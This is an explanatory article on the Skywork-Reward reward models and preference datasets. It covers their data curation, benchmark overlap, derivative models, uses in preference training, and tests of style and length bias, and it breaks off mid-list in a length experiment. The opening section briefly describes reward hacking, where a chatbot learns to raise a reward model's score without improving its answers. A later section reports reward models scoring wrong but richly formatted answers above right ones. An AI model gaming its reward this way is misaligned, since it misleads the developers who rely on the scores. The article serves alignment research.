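# The Skywork-Reward models and datasets in open alignment research

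## What the Skywork-Reward models and datasets are

Skywork-Reward is a family of reward models, along with datasets for training them, that the Chinese firm Skywork AI began to release in 2024. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots and to pick the best of several answers. The Skywork models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, and many research groups have used one instead of building their own. Flaws in the scores can therefore spread well beyond Skywork. If a reward model gives high scores for something other than quality, a chatbot trained on those scores can learn to raise its score without improving its responses, which researchers call reward hacking.

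The first generation (V1) appeared in 2024 in versions v0.1 and v0.2, with two models, of 8 and 27 billion parameters. The second (V2) followed in July 2025 with eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

### How reward models work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model in training, called the policy, writes a response and the reward model scores it. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy on preference pairs, without running a reward model during training. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. A reward model can still supply these labels beforehand by scoring several responses to a prompt, with the highest-scoring one marked as chosen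 and the lowest as rejected. In best-of-N, the policy writes N responses and the user keeps the one with the highest score, which requires no training.

Reward models themselves usually learn from preference pairs. Skywork's do so through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise comparisons into ratings. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The training loss for one pair is

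$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ of the score difference is the probability that the chosen response wins. Suppose the chosen response scores 12.0 and the rejected one 9.8. The gap is 2.2, the implied probability is about 0.90, and the loss is about 0.1. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.10 and the loss rises to 2.3. The pressure to widen the gap is proportional to one minus the probability, so the pair in the wrong order gets nine times the push.

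The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so training never fixes what a score of 12.0 means on its own. Scores for different prompts have no guaranteed common scale, and neither do scores from different models. For example, Skywork's V1 model card lists scores for a right and a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem about sharing apples. The 8B model gives them 13.69 and −9.19, and the 27B model gives them 0.56 and −8.5. Skywork's card for the main V2 model lists a score of 3.59 for the wrong answer to the same problem, which is higher than the V1 27B model's score for the right one. All three models rank the two answers correctly. Best-of-N and pair-labelling avoid this problem because they compare responses to the same prompt, but a single cut-off score for all prompts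 would not.

### The people behind the models

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe how they built V1. The report's nine authors are all at Skywork AI, which belongs to the technology company Kunlun, and Chris Yuhao Liu and Liang Zeng are listed as equal contributors. Liu also had an academic post or studentship at the University of California, Santa Cruz, according to the conference slides for *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In June 2026 Liu's profile on Hugging Face, where Skywork publishes its models, still showed Skywork as an organisation, but this account membership does not establish who employs Liu now.

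### The V1 data

Liu and Zeng's team built the Skywork-Reward dataset by pooling about 378,000 preference pairs from seven public datasets and cutting them to 81,973. Developers of reward models had been using mixtures of several hundred thousand to a few million pairs.

| Source | Pairs kept | Who wrote the responses | Who picked the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Humans and six language models | Human annotators |
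| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | Human annotators |
| Magpie Ultra | 27,785 | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air | 42 | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM |

The four Magpie datasets supply 59,539 pairs, or 73% of the total, and humans labelled none of them. A Llama model received only the opening markers of a conversation and generated the user's request. A Llama model then wrote five responses, and ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from another group, scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. V1 therefore learned its preferences mostly from ArmoRM's scores. Human judgments were the basis for 17% of all pairs.

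The team also used ArmoRM's scores to decide which Magpie pairs to keep. They ranked the pairs by the average score of their two responses and kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. This rule favours pairs in which both responses score well over pairs with a wide gap between the scores. Mathematics made up half of the Magpie selection, and creative writing made up 1.3%.

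ArmoRM often scored responses from the small Llama 3 8B model above those from the 70B models. The team attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from every Magpie Air score and 0.05 from every score in the older Pro set, so that the stronger generators came out ahead. They say they did not search for the best offsets. The correction changed which pairs were selected, but not which response ArmoRM scored higher within each pair, and a scorer that misjudges the output of larger models could be getting those comparisons wrong too.

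Among the smaller sources, HelpSteer2 has annotators rate responses on five attributes, and the team took only pairs in which the chosen response had the higher helpfulness rating. OffsetBias consists of pairs whose rejected response looks well-formed but contains a specific error, and is meant to correct reward models that score responses by appearance. WildGuardMix is a safety dataset in which the chosen response is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a compliant answer if it is harmless. An early version of the reward model already handled the ordinary WildGuardMix pairs, so the team kept only the adversarial ones, whose prompts disguise their intent. Training on all the adversarial pairs reduced general preference accuracy more than it improved safety. For V1, the team therefore kept only those that the early model already ranked correctly and left out the ones it got wrong. This improved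 safety with almost no loss elsewhere.

### V1 training and scores

The base models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it. The team replaced each model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, then trained the models for two passes over the data.

The Skywork team tested its models on RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 items from 23 sources, each a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and measures how often a reward model scores the chosen response higher. The overall score is the average of four categories: chat, "chat hard" (pairs built to mislead), safety and reasoning. The 8B model scored 92.5 and the 27B model 93.8, which put the 27B model at the top of the public leaderboard in October 2024.

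To see how much the data mattered, Liu and colleagues trained the same two base models separately on Preference 700K, a mixture of about 700,000 pairs from eight sources, and on their own unfiltered pool.

| Training data | 8B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Unfiltered pool (378K) | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Filtered set (80K) | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the switch of sources, and the filtering adds only 0.7 and 1.2 points. *Skywork-Reward: Bag of Tricks for Reward Modeling in LLMs* presents the result as a case of quality over quantity, but these figures support a narrower conclusion. Getting the same result from a fifth of the data is still useful. Nearly all of the advantage over Preference 700K is in the chat-hard category, where the 8B model's score rose from 67.3 to 87.3. ArmoRM itself scores 76.8 there, so its labels are unlikely to be the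 whole explanation, and the adversarial OffsetBias pairs probably account for a good part of the improvement.

The team also tried seven other loss functions on the 27B model, most of them meant to force a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses. None beat plain Bradley-Terry, which scored 93.8, but several came so close that the differences mean little. A version with a temperature setting scored 93.7, and one that puts more weight on hard pairs scored 93.6. Only a cross-entropy loss did clearly worse, at 87.6. It pushes each chosen score up and each rejected score down separately, which requires an absolute scale that pairwise data cannot provide.

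### Overlap with the test

While Skywork was writing the report, the RewardBench team told it that some of its training prompts also appeared in the benchmark. Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra. The RewardBench team suspects that Llama 3.1 405B was trained on those prompts and reproduced them when asked to generate new ones. A script that looks for shared runs of seven to thirteen words found 5,402 matching prompts in the dataset. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs and published the rest as v0.2, which still has 445 matches. Preference 700K has 15,349, so this overlap did not favour Skywork in the comparison above.

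The cleaning was less thorough than those totals suggest. The matches in v0.1 involved 673 RewardBench prompts, and the few that remain in v0.2 still involve 460. But the overlap is in the prompts and does not give the model the test's labelled responses, so the leak is milder than the word "contamination" implies.

Retraining on v0.2 raised the scores to 93.1 for the 8B model and 94.3 for the 27B. If leakage had inflated the original scores, removing the leaked pairs should have lowered them. Liu and colleagues guess that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, but they do not settle the question. They also used a small validation set to decide when to stop the new runs, a step they do not describe for the original runs, so the cleaning may not explain the whole increase. When they removed every matching pair, the results barely changed.

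A stronger reason to doubt the benchmark is that Skywork, which had the top model on the leaderboard, no longer trusted further gains on it. According to the report, the team filtered the data again after the release, by hand and with several language models, down to 66,000 pairs, and then added 20,000 from the discarded Magpie data. Models trained on this set scored 95.5 and 96.8 on RewardBench. Skywork did not release them, partly because it was "unclear whether the high RewardBench scores reflect overfitting" or a better signal for RLHF.

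### V2: forty million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise in RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably come with gains on newer tests. They blamed the preference data, so they set out to collect far more of it and check it better. Their raw dataset, SynPref-40M, contains 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote some or all of the text in over 99% of the pairs, and 73% of the pairs involve information-seeking or coding requests.

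The curation has two stages. Stage 1 covers about a million pairs and starts from the V1 v0.2 dataset. For every pair, language models first write a short description: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer should have, and a guideline for judging this particular case. Human annotators then check a portion of the pairs against these descriptions. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but the final judgment is theirs. The results are the "gold" labels. Labels that come from language models are "silver". The team then went through the following loop eight times:

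1. They train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver pairs and keep the version that does best on the gold pairs.
2. They find the gold pairs that this model gets wrong or is unsure about, and pull similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If the model gives the correct label a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, they fetch eight neighbours. Otherwise they fetch $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a pair at 0.6 brings in four and a pair at 0.9 brings in one.
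3. For each new pair they look up similar gold pairs and put them, with their human labels, into the prompt of several strong language models as worked examples. The models vote, and the outcome becomes a new silver label. Annotators add more gold labels as well.

V1 had kept the safety pairs that its early model already got right, whereas this loop goes looking for what the model gets wrong.

Stage 2 filters the remaining tens of millions of pairs without any human labelling. The team trains a second reward model on the gold pairs alone. A pair stays in the dataset if its original label agrees with this model and with either the best Stage 1 model or the language-model judges. The team uses the judges only on pairs where the best Stage 1 model disagrees with the label. This process kept about 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

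Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labeling over roughly nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week and $0.10 to $0.70 per label. The paper reports fewer than 500,000 fully human-checked pairs, but the weekly rate implies a total closer to 100,000. Some annotators in the later rounds were the authors.

This small share seems to account for most of the improvement. In a controlled test of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The annotators' method also mattered. Starting from 71.0, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. Adding the written descriptions raised it to 72.1, and the full protocol with search and other tools raised it to 74.2. Over all eight rounds, the pipeline without human guidance levelled off at around 74, compared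 with 79 for the human-guided version and 83 when the team also put rejected pairs back in with their labels reversed. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. The no-human comparison covers only Stage 1, and all of these scores come from benchmarks, but the differences are large and consistent.

Liu and colleagues also had people judge random samples of the labels that Stage 2 kept and those it would reverse. The people agreed with 86% of the kept labels, so they would dispute about one in seven, and with 92% of the reversals. When the V1 models did the filtering instead, agreement on reversals was 57% for the 8B model and 61% for the 27B, not far above the 50% expected by chance. That is a poor result for models that score above 90 on RewardBench, although reversals are by definition cases where a model contradicts an existing label.

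Annotators judged "human preference" by guidelines that language models had drafted, rather than by their own tastes, and could use language models for help. The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial cases and discarded pairs that an annotator could not decide. The team acknowledges that the method may miss minority preferences.

Skywork trained seven models on the 26 million pairs, again with the Bradley-Terry loss: four based on Qwen3 (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B), two on Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) and one on Llama 3.1 (8B). For an eighth model, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, it added the discarded pairs with their labels reversed. The two Llama 3.1 models score 96.4 and 97.8 on RewardBench, and their lead over V1 is much larger on newer benchmarks.

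### What is open

All the V1 and V2 weights are on Hugging Face. The V1 models use Skywork's own community licence, which allows commercial use under certain conditions. According to Skywork's GitHub page, the V2 licences depend on the base model. The Qwen3 versions use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the Llama versions use Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 community licences. Skywork calls the model with reversed pairs experimental and advises against using it in products.

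The V1 preference data is public too, including the 4,957 pairs that Skywork removed. Skywork does not appear to have released SynPref-40M, the V2 preference data. The V2 paper says that the source licences permit redistribution and describes licence and attribution files for the dataset, which looks like preparation for a release. But the GitHub page links to the eight models and to no dataset. On the Hugging Face page for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reader asked whether the team would open-source the data, and the question still had no reply in May 2026. The ICLR 2026 version, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, no longer mentions SynPref-40M in its abstract. Without the dataset, outsiders have only V2's scores to examine and cannot trace an odd one back to the pairs behind it, as they can with V1.

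## How other researchers have used the models and the data

Other groups adopted the Skywork-Reward preference data so quickly that Liu and colleagues could cite four papers using it in their V1 report, published in October 2024.

Much of the models' appeal is practical. An 8B reward model takes up about 16 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so a single data-centre GPU can run it. It needs only one pass over each response, and a program can sort the scores or use them directly in a training formula. A general language model acting as a judge is often several times larger and may have to write out an assessment before giving a score. In the V2 paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger base models give better reward models, but they stopped at 8 billion parameters to limit training costs and make deployment easier. The models' open weights and high leaderboard rank added to their appeal.

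### New reward models from Skywork's weights and data

A group that wants its own reward model can start from Skywork's weights, train on Skywork's preference pairs, or do both. The best-known derivatives are URM, QRM, GRM and INF-ORM. LDL-Reward is often listed with them, but its connection to Skywork is unconfirmed.

| Model | Taken from Skywork | Main change | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
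| URM (8B) | V1 8B weights, V1 data | Rates several qualities, with uncertainty, and combines them | 92.9 |
| QRM (27B) | V1 27B v0.2 weights, v0.2 data | Predicts a distribution of scores | 94.4 |
| GRM (8B, fine-tuned version) | V1 data | Constrains the model's internal activations during training | 91.5 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | v0.2 data | Gives clear preferences more weight and averages two models | 95.1 |
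| LDL-Reward (27B) | Unconfirmed | Treats each rating as a spread of nearby ratings | 95.0 |

INF-ORM shows what a group can do with the data alone. Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, describe four steps:

1. They took the v0.2 pairs and had GPT-4o grade how much better each chosen response was, from 1 (slightly) to 3 (much better).
2. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the Bradley-Terry loss multiplied by that grade, $d$, and a constant, $\alpha$:

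$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\, d\, \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

3. They replaced the single output layer with a small two-layer network.
4. They trained two such models and averaged them.

Changing the grades from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 3 and 10 improved the results. A "much better" pair then counted ten times as much as a "slightly better" one. The two models scored 94.3 and 94.4 on RewardBench, and averaging the two models raised the score to 95.1. Skywork's 27B model had already scored 94.3 with the same pairs, so before averaging, the graded loss and a base model more than twice as large had raised the RewardBench score by at most 0.1 points.

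QRM also reuses the weights. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, proposed predicting a distribution instead of a single score. The 27B version starts from Skywork's v0.2 model and estimates 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of the five qualities rated in HelpSteer2: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The 0.05 quantile, for example, is the value that a rating should fall below 5% of the time. A wide spread indicates an uncertain rating. Dorka trained another component on Skywork's v0.2 pairs to set how much each quality counts. The reward is the mean of the combined distribution. These changes raised the RewardBench score by 0.1.

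URM, by Lou and colleagues, takes a similar approach with the 8B model. *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on a newer reward-modelling method, describes URM as a Skywork base with a new output layer that rates separate qualities and allows for uncertainty.

GRM's developers add a training term that acts on the model's internal activations, to help its scores generalise to unfamiliar responses. The V2 paper lists GRM among the models that used Skywork's data, but *AdaJudge* reports that one version, GRM-llama3-8B-distill, was trained on Preference 700K. Both can be true, because GRM has several versions.

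The evidence that LDL-Reward used Skywork's work is even weaker. *Label Distribution Learning for Reward Model*, by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, gives Google's Gemma 2 27B as the base model and does not mention Skywork's weights or data. Their method turns a rating of 3.5 into a bell curve that also gives some weight to 3.4 and 3.6, trains the model to predict that curve, and then learns from preference pairs how to combine several curves into one score. Their code example is an arithmetic problem about sharing apples, as on Skywork's model card, but even if the researchers copied it, that would not show that they used the weights.

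The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), whose researchers built RewardBench, also used the data. Its model card for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 lists Skywork's v0.2 pairs and Ai2's own preference mixture as training data. Skywork recommends v0.2 over v0.1 for anyone testing on RewardBench, because some v0.1 prompts overlap with the benchmark's.

Download counts add little to this evidence. At one point, Hugging Face listed 1,303 monthly downloads for INF-ORM and 157 for the 27B version of QRM. A whole laboratory can share one download, an automated job can download the same file many times, and neither figure measures what anyone did with the model.

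### Sixteen of the top twenty

In the V2 paper, Liu and colleagues counted 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench that either shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had been trained on very similar data. They took this as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024. The count depends on what they regard as "very similar", and they were arguing for the value of a new dataset, but an earlier leaderboard shows a similar pattern. In the top ten that Yang and colleagues reproduced in December 2024, four models are Skywork's own and three more are INF-ORM, QRM and URM.

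Shared origins matter for any study that trains with one reward model and evaluates with another. Suppose a group trains a policy on scores from Skywork's V1 8B model, then reports that URM also rates the new policy higher. URM started from the same weights, so if the Skywork model scores a trait such as confident phrasing too highly, URM may well do the same, and both scores will rise whether or not the responses improve. INF-ORM would be a somewhat better check because it has different starting weights, but most of its labels still come from ArmoRM through Skywork's dataset. V2 is not fully independent of V1 either, since its curation began with the V1 pairs and both generations include a model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

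The models' names don't show any of this, so a researcher who wants a second opinion has to look up what each model was trained from and who or what labelled its training pairs.

The problem is milder in comparisons between reward models. *AdaJudge* includes both V1 models and URM among its outside baselines. Because these three models are related, beating all of them is weaker evidence than beating three unrelated models.

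### Labelling preference pairs for Apertus

*Apertus* (2025) documents in detail how one team used Skywork's scores to label pairs in advance. Apertus is a pair of open language models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, from the Swiss AI Initiative. After ordinary instruction training, the team prepared the data for the next stage as follows:

1. They collected prompts from a public preference dataset and had a language model, Qwen3-32B, separate out the ideologically controversial ones. That left 380,537 prompts.
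2. For each prompt, five Llama and Qwen models wrote 11 responses between them, and Apertus wrote ten.
3. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the responses. At 21 per prompt, that comes to about eight million scores.
4. The team sampled one response from those that outscored all ten of Apertus's own, and another from those below the 20th percentile of Apertus's scores.

In test runs with DPO, these two became the chosen and rejected responses. For the final models the team used a related method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), which also works from scores computed in advance. It replaces each raw score with a rank among Apertus's ten responses to the same prompt:

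$$R_q(x, y) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\{r(x, y_j) \le r(x, y)\}$$

A response that scores at least as high as seven of the ten gets 0.7. Training then makes high-ranked responses more likely and low-ranked ones less likely, by an amount that depends on the rank. Using ranks avoids comparing Skywork's scores across prompts, where they have no common scale. But it also loses information, because every response that beats all ten gets 1.0, regardless of the margin. The two methods gave similar results for the 8B model, and QRPO did better for the 70B.

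The team says it chose Skywork for its high ranking on reward-model benchmarks in summer 2025, and cites Skywork's own paper for this. Early experiments suggested that the exact quality of the selected responses had only a weak effect on the result. If so, random scoring errors probably did little harm, though a consistent bias would still push all the pairs in the same direction.

The team argues that ready-made reward models do not generally account for the values of a specific population. For the 72,698 controversial prompts, they therefore used Qwen3-32B instead of Skywork to grade responses against the Swiss AI Charter, a set of eleven principles that draws on Swiss constitutional values. The method for sorting prompts agreed with human labels 73% of the time, so Skywork probably scored some controversial prompts anyway.

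*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes preference training with Qwen language models as judges. One version generates and judges new responses throughout training. For the 8B policy, the 27-billion-parameter judge used 8 of the 24 computing nodes. To speed up scoring, the team had it grade only helpfulness instead of four qualities. A small reward model with a single output avoids much of that computation.

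### Supplying the reward during training

In reinforcement learning the reward model has to score new responses at every step. The two usual algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Both make a response more likely if it scored better than expected, and both limit how much a single update can change the policy. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected score. GRPO does without that network: it samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score $r_i$ with the group's average:

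$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}$$

Four responses with scores of 13, 11, 9 and 7 get normalized values of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding 5 to all four scores or doubling them leaves these values unchanged, which suits Bradley-Terry scores because they have no fixed zero. But dividing by the standard deviation also turns nearly identical scores into full-sized rewards and penalties, so tiny differences between responses can matter as much as large ones.

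*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the V1 model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B as its reward model. The paper compares GRPO with a new algorithm, DPPO, that limits each update in a different way. One experiment trains Gemma-2-9B-It on prompts from UltraFeedback, and another trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on prompts from HH-RLHF. Both datasets are public preference datasets. In both experiments, DPPO reached higher Skywork scores than GRPO, and reached them faster. The description of the experiments doesn't explain the choice of reward model, which was already a generation old. The choice may not matter much for comparing two algorithms, as long as both are trained with the same reward. But a higher score shows only that DPPO is better at raising that score. The paper therefore also tests the Qwen3 policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares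 their responses with those of a reference model.

Researchers also use Skywork's models as baselines for new reward methods. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) introduces a 14-billion-parameter language model that checks whether responses follow instructions. The paper compares GRPO runs on the same policies with three sources of reward: the new critic, the larger language model QwQ-32B, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M. The Skywork model is the experimental one with reversed pairs. It is a sensible baseline because it has the highest benchmark scores in the family, but results with it may not hold for the main V2 model.

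### Choosing the best of several answers

How much best-of-N can help depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If each answer has an independent 30% chance of being right, at least one of eight will be right about 94% of the time. A perfect reward model would therefore reach 94% accuracy, compared with 30% for random selection.

Liu and colleagues tested best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the best of N responses, on PPE Correctness. This benchmark has 32 language-model responses per prompt on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Accuracy rose with N for all eight V2 models on all five tasks, except for the 1.7B model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Skywork ran these tests on its own models, and they cover only questions with known answers, while a reward model is most useful where there is no answer key.

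To find the better response in each pair, the Apertus team uses a rule similar to best-of-N. The team also looks for a response that outscores a whole group, but uses it as training data instead of giving it to a user.

### Standing in for human judgement

Some researchers use reward models to estimate which of two responses people would prefer when asking people would cost too much. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses them this way to audit public preference datasets. It scores both responses in each pair and subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score. A negative result means that the reward model's ranking contradicts the dataset's label.

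The main scorer in the audit is FsfairX, an 8B reward model that the paper describes as strongly aligned with human preferences. The paper repeats the scoring with a V1 Skywork model for two datasets, TuluDPO and ORPO. The Skywork model separated many pairs more widely but also produced more large negative gaps. The paper interprets this as higher variance and describes FsfairX as more stable.

The two models' scores are in different units, so the size of the gaps does not show which model is more reliable. Doubling every Skywork score, for example, would double every gap without reversing any of the model's judgements. It is fairer to compare how often each model disagrees with the labels.

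Even agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the judgements compared in this audit are not fully independent. ArmoRM, which labelled 73% of the V1 pairs, is an extension of FsfairX.

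## What tests of the scores show about style, length and other biases

V1's lead on RewardBench did not carry over to newer tests. Across the seven benchmarks that Liu and colleagues report in the V2 paper, including RewardBench, the V1 8B model (v0.2) averages 69.1 and the main V2 model, which has the same base model, averages 85.8. V2 leads by only 3.3 points on RewardBench but by an average of 19 on the other six. In the table, "V2 Llama 8B" is the main V2 model, and QRM is the derivative that Dorka built from V1's 27B weights.

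| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RMB | RM-Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 8B (v0.2) | 93.1 | 71.8 | 66.6 | 64.7 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| V1 27B (v0.2) | 94.3 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| QRM 27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 53.4 | 65.9 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 57.5 | 65.0 |
| V2 Qwen 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
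| V2 Qwen 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 85.8 |

PPE Preference consists of about 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' responses. JudgeBench, like PPE Correctness, uses questions with checkable answers. Guessing randomly between two responses scores 50%, so the V1 models' scores of 62 to 64 on PPE are poor for models that score above 93 on RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

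The smallest V2 model's results show how misleading the old RewardBench leaderboard had become. The model has less than a tenth of the parameters of the V1 8B model and scores eight points lower on RewardBench, but it scores higher on five of the other six benchmarks.

### QRM's collapse on RMB

For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected user prompts from 49 kinds of situations, had 14 language models respond, and had GPT-4 rate the responses on a five-point scale. Some test items are pairs of responses and others are lists. A reward model passes a list only if it scores the best response above every other one.

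QRM scores 94.4 on RewardBench and 53.4 on RMB. Until someone reruns QRM, its RMB score is weak evidence of overfitting. The gap could come from tuning to RewardBench that damaged performance elsewhere, or from a fault in how Skywork ran QRM on the other benchmarks. QRM also scores 76.7 on RewardBench 2, slightly more than the Skywork model it started from, which would be unlikely if tuning had left it almost unable to judge quality. The 27B models do seem sensitive to how they are run. For the original V1 27B model, Zhou and colleagues report 60.2 on RMB, while the V2 paper reports 69.5. For the V1 8B model, the two papers report 69.3 and 69.2.

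RMB is also limited by its reliance on GPT-4's labels. Three people who judged a sample of 200 pairs agreed with those labels 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness. V2 Llama 8B scores 86.4 on RMB, so it may agree with GPT-4 more often than people do. Some of the human disagreement is surely error, but a model that improves from 80 to 86 on RMB may not be any better at predicting what people want.

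### Style against substance in RM-Bench

A reward model can do well on ordinary pairs by favouring longer, better-formatted responses, because better responses often have these features. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from correctness. Its 1,327 items cover chat, safety, mathematics and code, and each has a right and a wrong response. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both, so a reward model gains little from recognising the writer. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

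Three right versions and three wrong versions make nine comparisons per item:

- **Normal:** both responses have the same style (three comparisons).
- **Easy:** the right response has the richer style (three comparisons).
- **Hard:** the wrong response has the richer style (three comparisons).

The chat items, for example, can pair a correct answer of about 40 tokens with a formatted wrong answer of about 490. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three levels. The first row below comes from the RM-Bench paper and the others from the V2 paper.

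| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 8B (v0.1) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| V1 8B (v0.2) | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| V1 27B (v0.2) | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| V2 Qwen 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| V2 Qwen 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

All the V1 models score below 50% on the hard comparisons. A model that couldn't tell right from wrong would still score 50%, so style must be leading these models to prefer some wrong answers. The effect is strongest in mathematics and code, where correctness is easiest to define. The original 8B model got 28.4% on hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it scored the wrong but better-presented solution higher about seven times in ten.

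The 8B v0.2 model scores 70.5 on easy comparisons, lower than on normal ones and far below its predecessor's 89.0. This is odd, because a bias toward rich formatting should raise the easy score. The 27B model shows style bias more clearly, scoring 47 points higher on easy comparisons than on hard ones.

V2 Llama 8B narrows that gap to 10.5 points. V2 Qwen 8B is about the same size and has the same training data, but its gap is still 22 points, and the 0.6B model's is 35. Better data evidently helped, but the base model matters too, so a user who picks a small V2 model for speed still gets much of the earlier style bias. The RM-Bench and RMB papers are older than V2, so the V2 scores on both benchmarks come from Skywork's own tests.

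### RewardBench 2 as an outside check

Ai2, which built the original benchmark, has tested V2 itself. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts. About 70% are real user requests that had not appeared in public datasets, which makes it harder for a reward model to benefit from having seen the test. Most items have one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so random guessing gets 25%.

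V2 Llama 8B tops their table at 84.1, the same score Skywork reports. They report 78.4 for V2 Qwen 8B, against Skywork's 78.2, and its scores in individual categories also differ slightly, which suggests they ran the tests themselves instead of copying Skywork's numbers. This is good independent support for V2's lead, although it is smaller than on RM-Bench. The original V1 models score 73.1 (8B) and 75.8 (27B).

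V2 Llama 8B improves most on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without using the letter "u". It gets 66.3% of these right, compared with 42.5% for the V1 8B model. Another category, "Ties", has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the right answers. V2 Llama 8B scores 81.2 on Ties, slightly below the V1 27B model's 82.6, and V2 Qwen 0.6B scores only 34.0. The category matters for training because a model that scores "red" well above "green" rewards the policy for saying "red" every time.

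Malik and colleagues also compared models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The two sets of scores correlated less strongly for other groups' models than for models the team had trained itself. The team takes this as a possible sign that developers had been optimising for the first version.

### A penalty for long answers

Benchmarks measure how often a reward model errs but do not always show why. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of a response at a time and measured the effect on the score. They tested three Skywork models (V2 Qwen 0.6B, V2 Qwen 8B and V2 Llama 8B), Ai2's 8B reward model and an older, weaker one based on DeBERTa. The DeBERTa model often behaves differently from the others, so the five-model averages can misrepresent Skywork's models.

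The length test uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempts each problem 100 times.
2. The researchers check the answers and pick one correct solution and one incorrect solution. These average 171 and 184 words.
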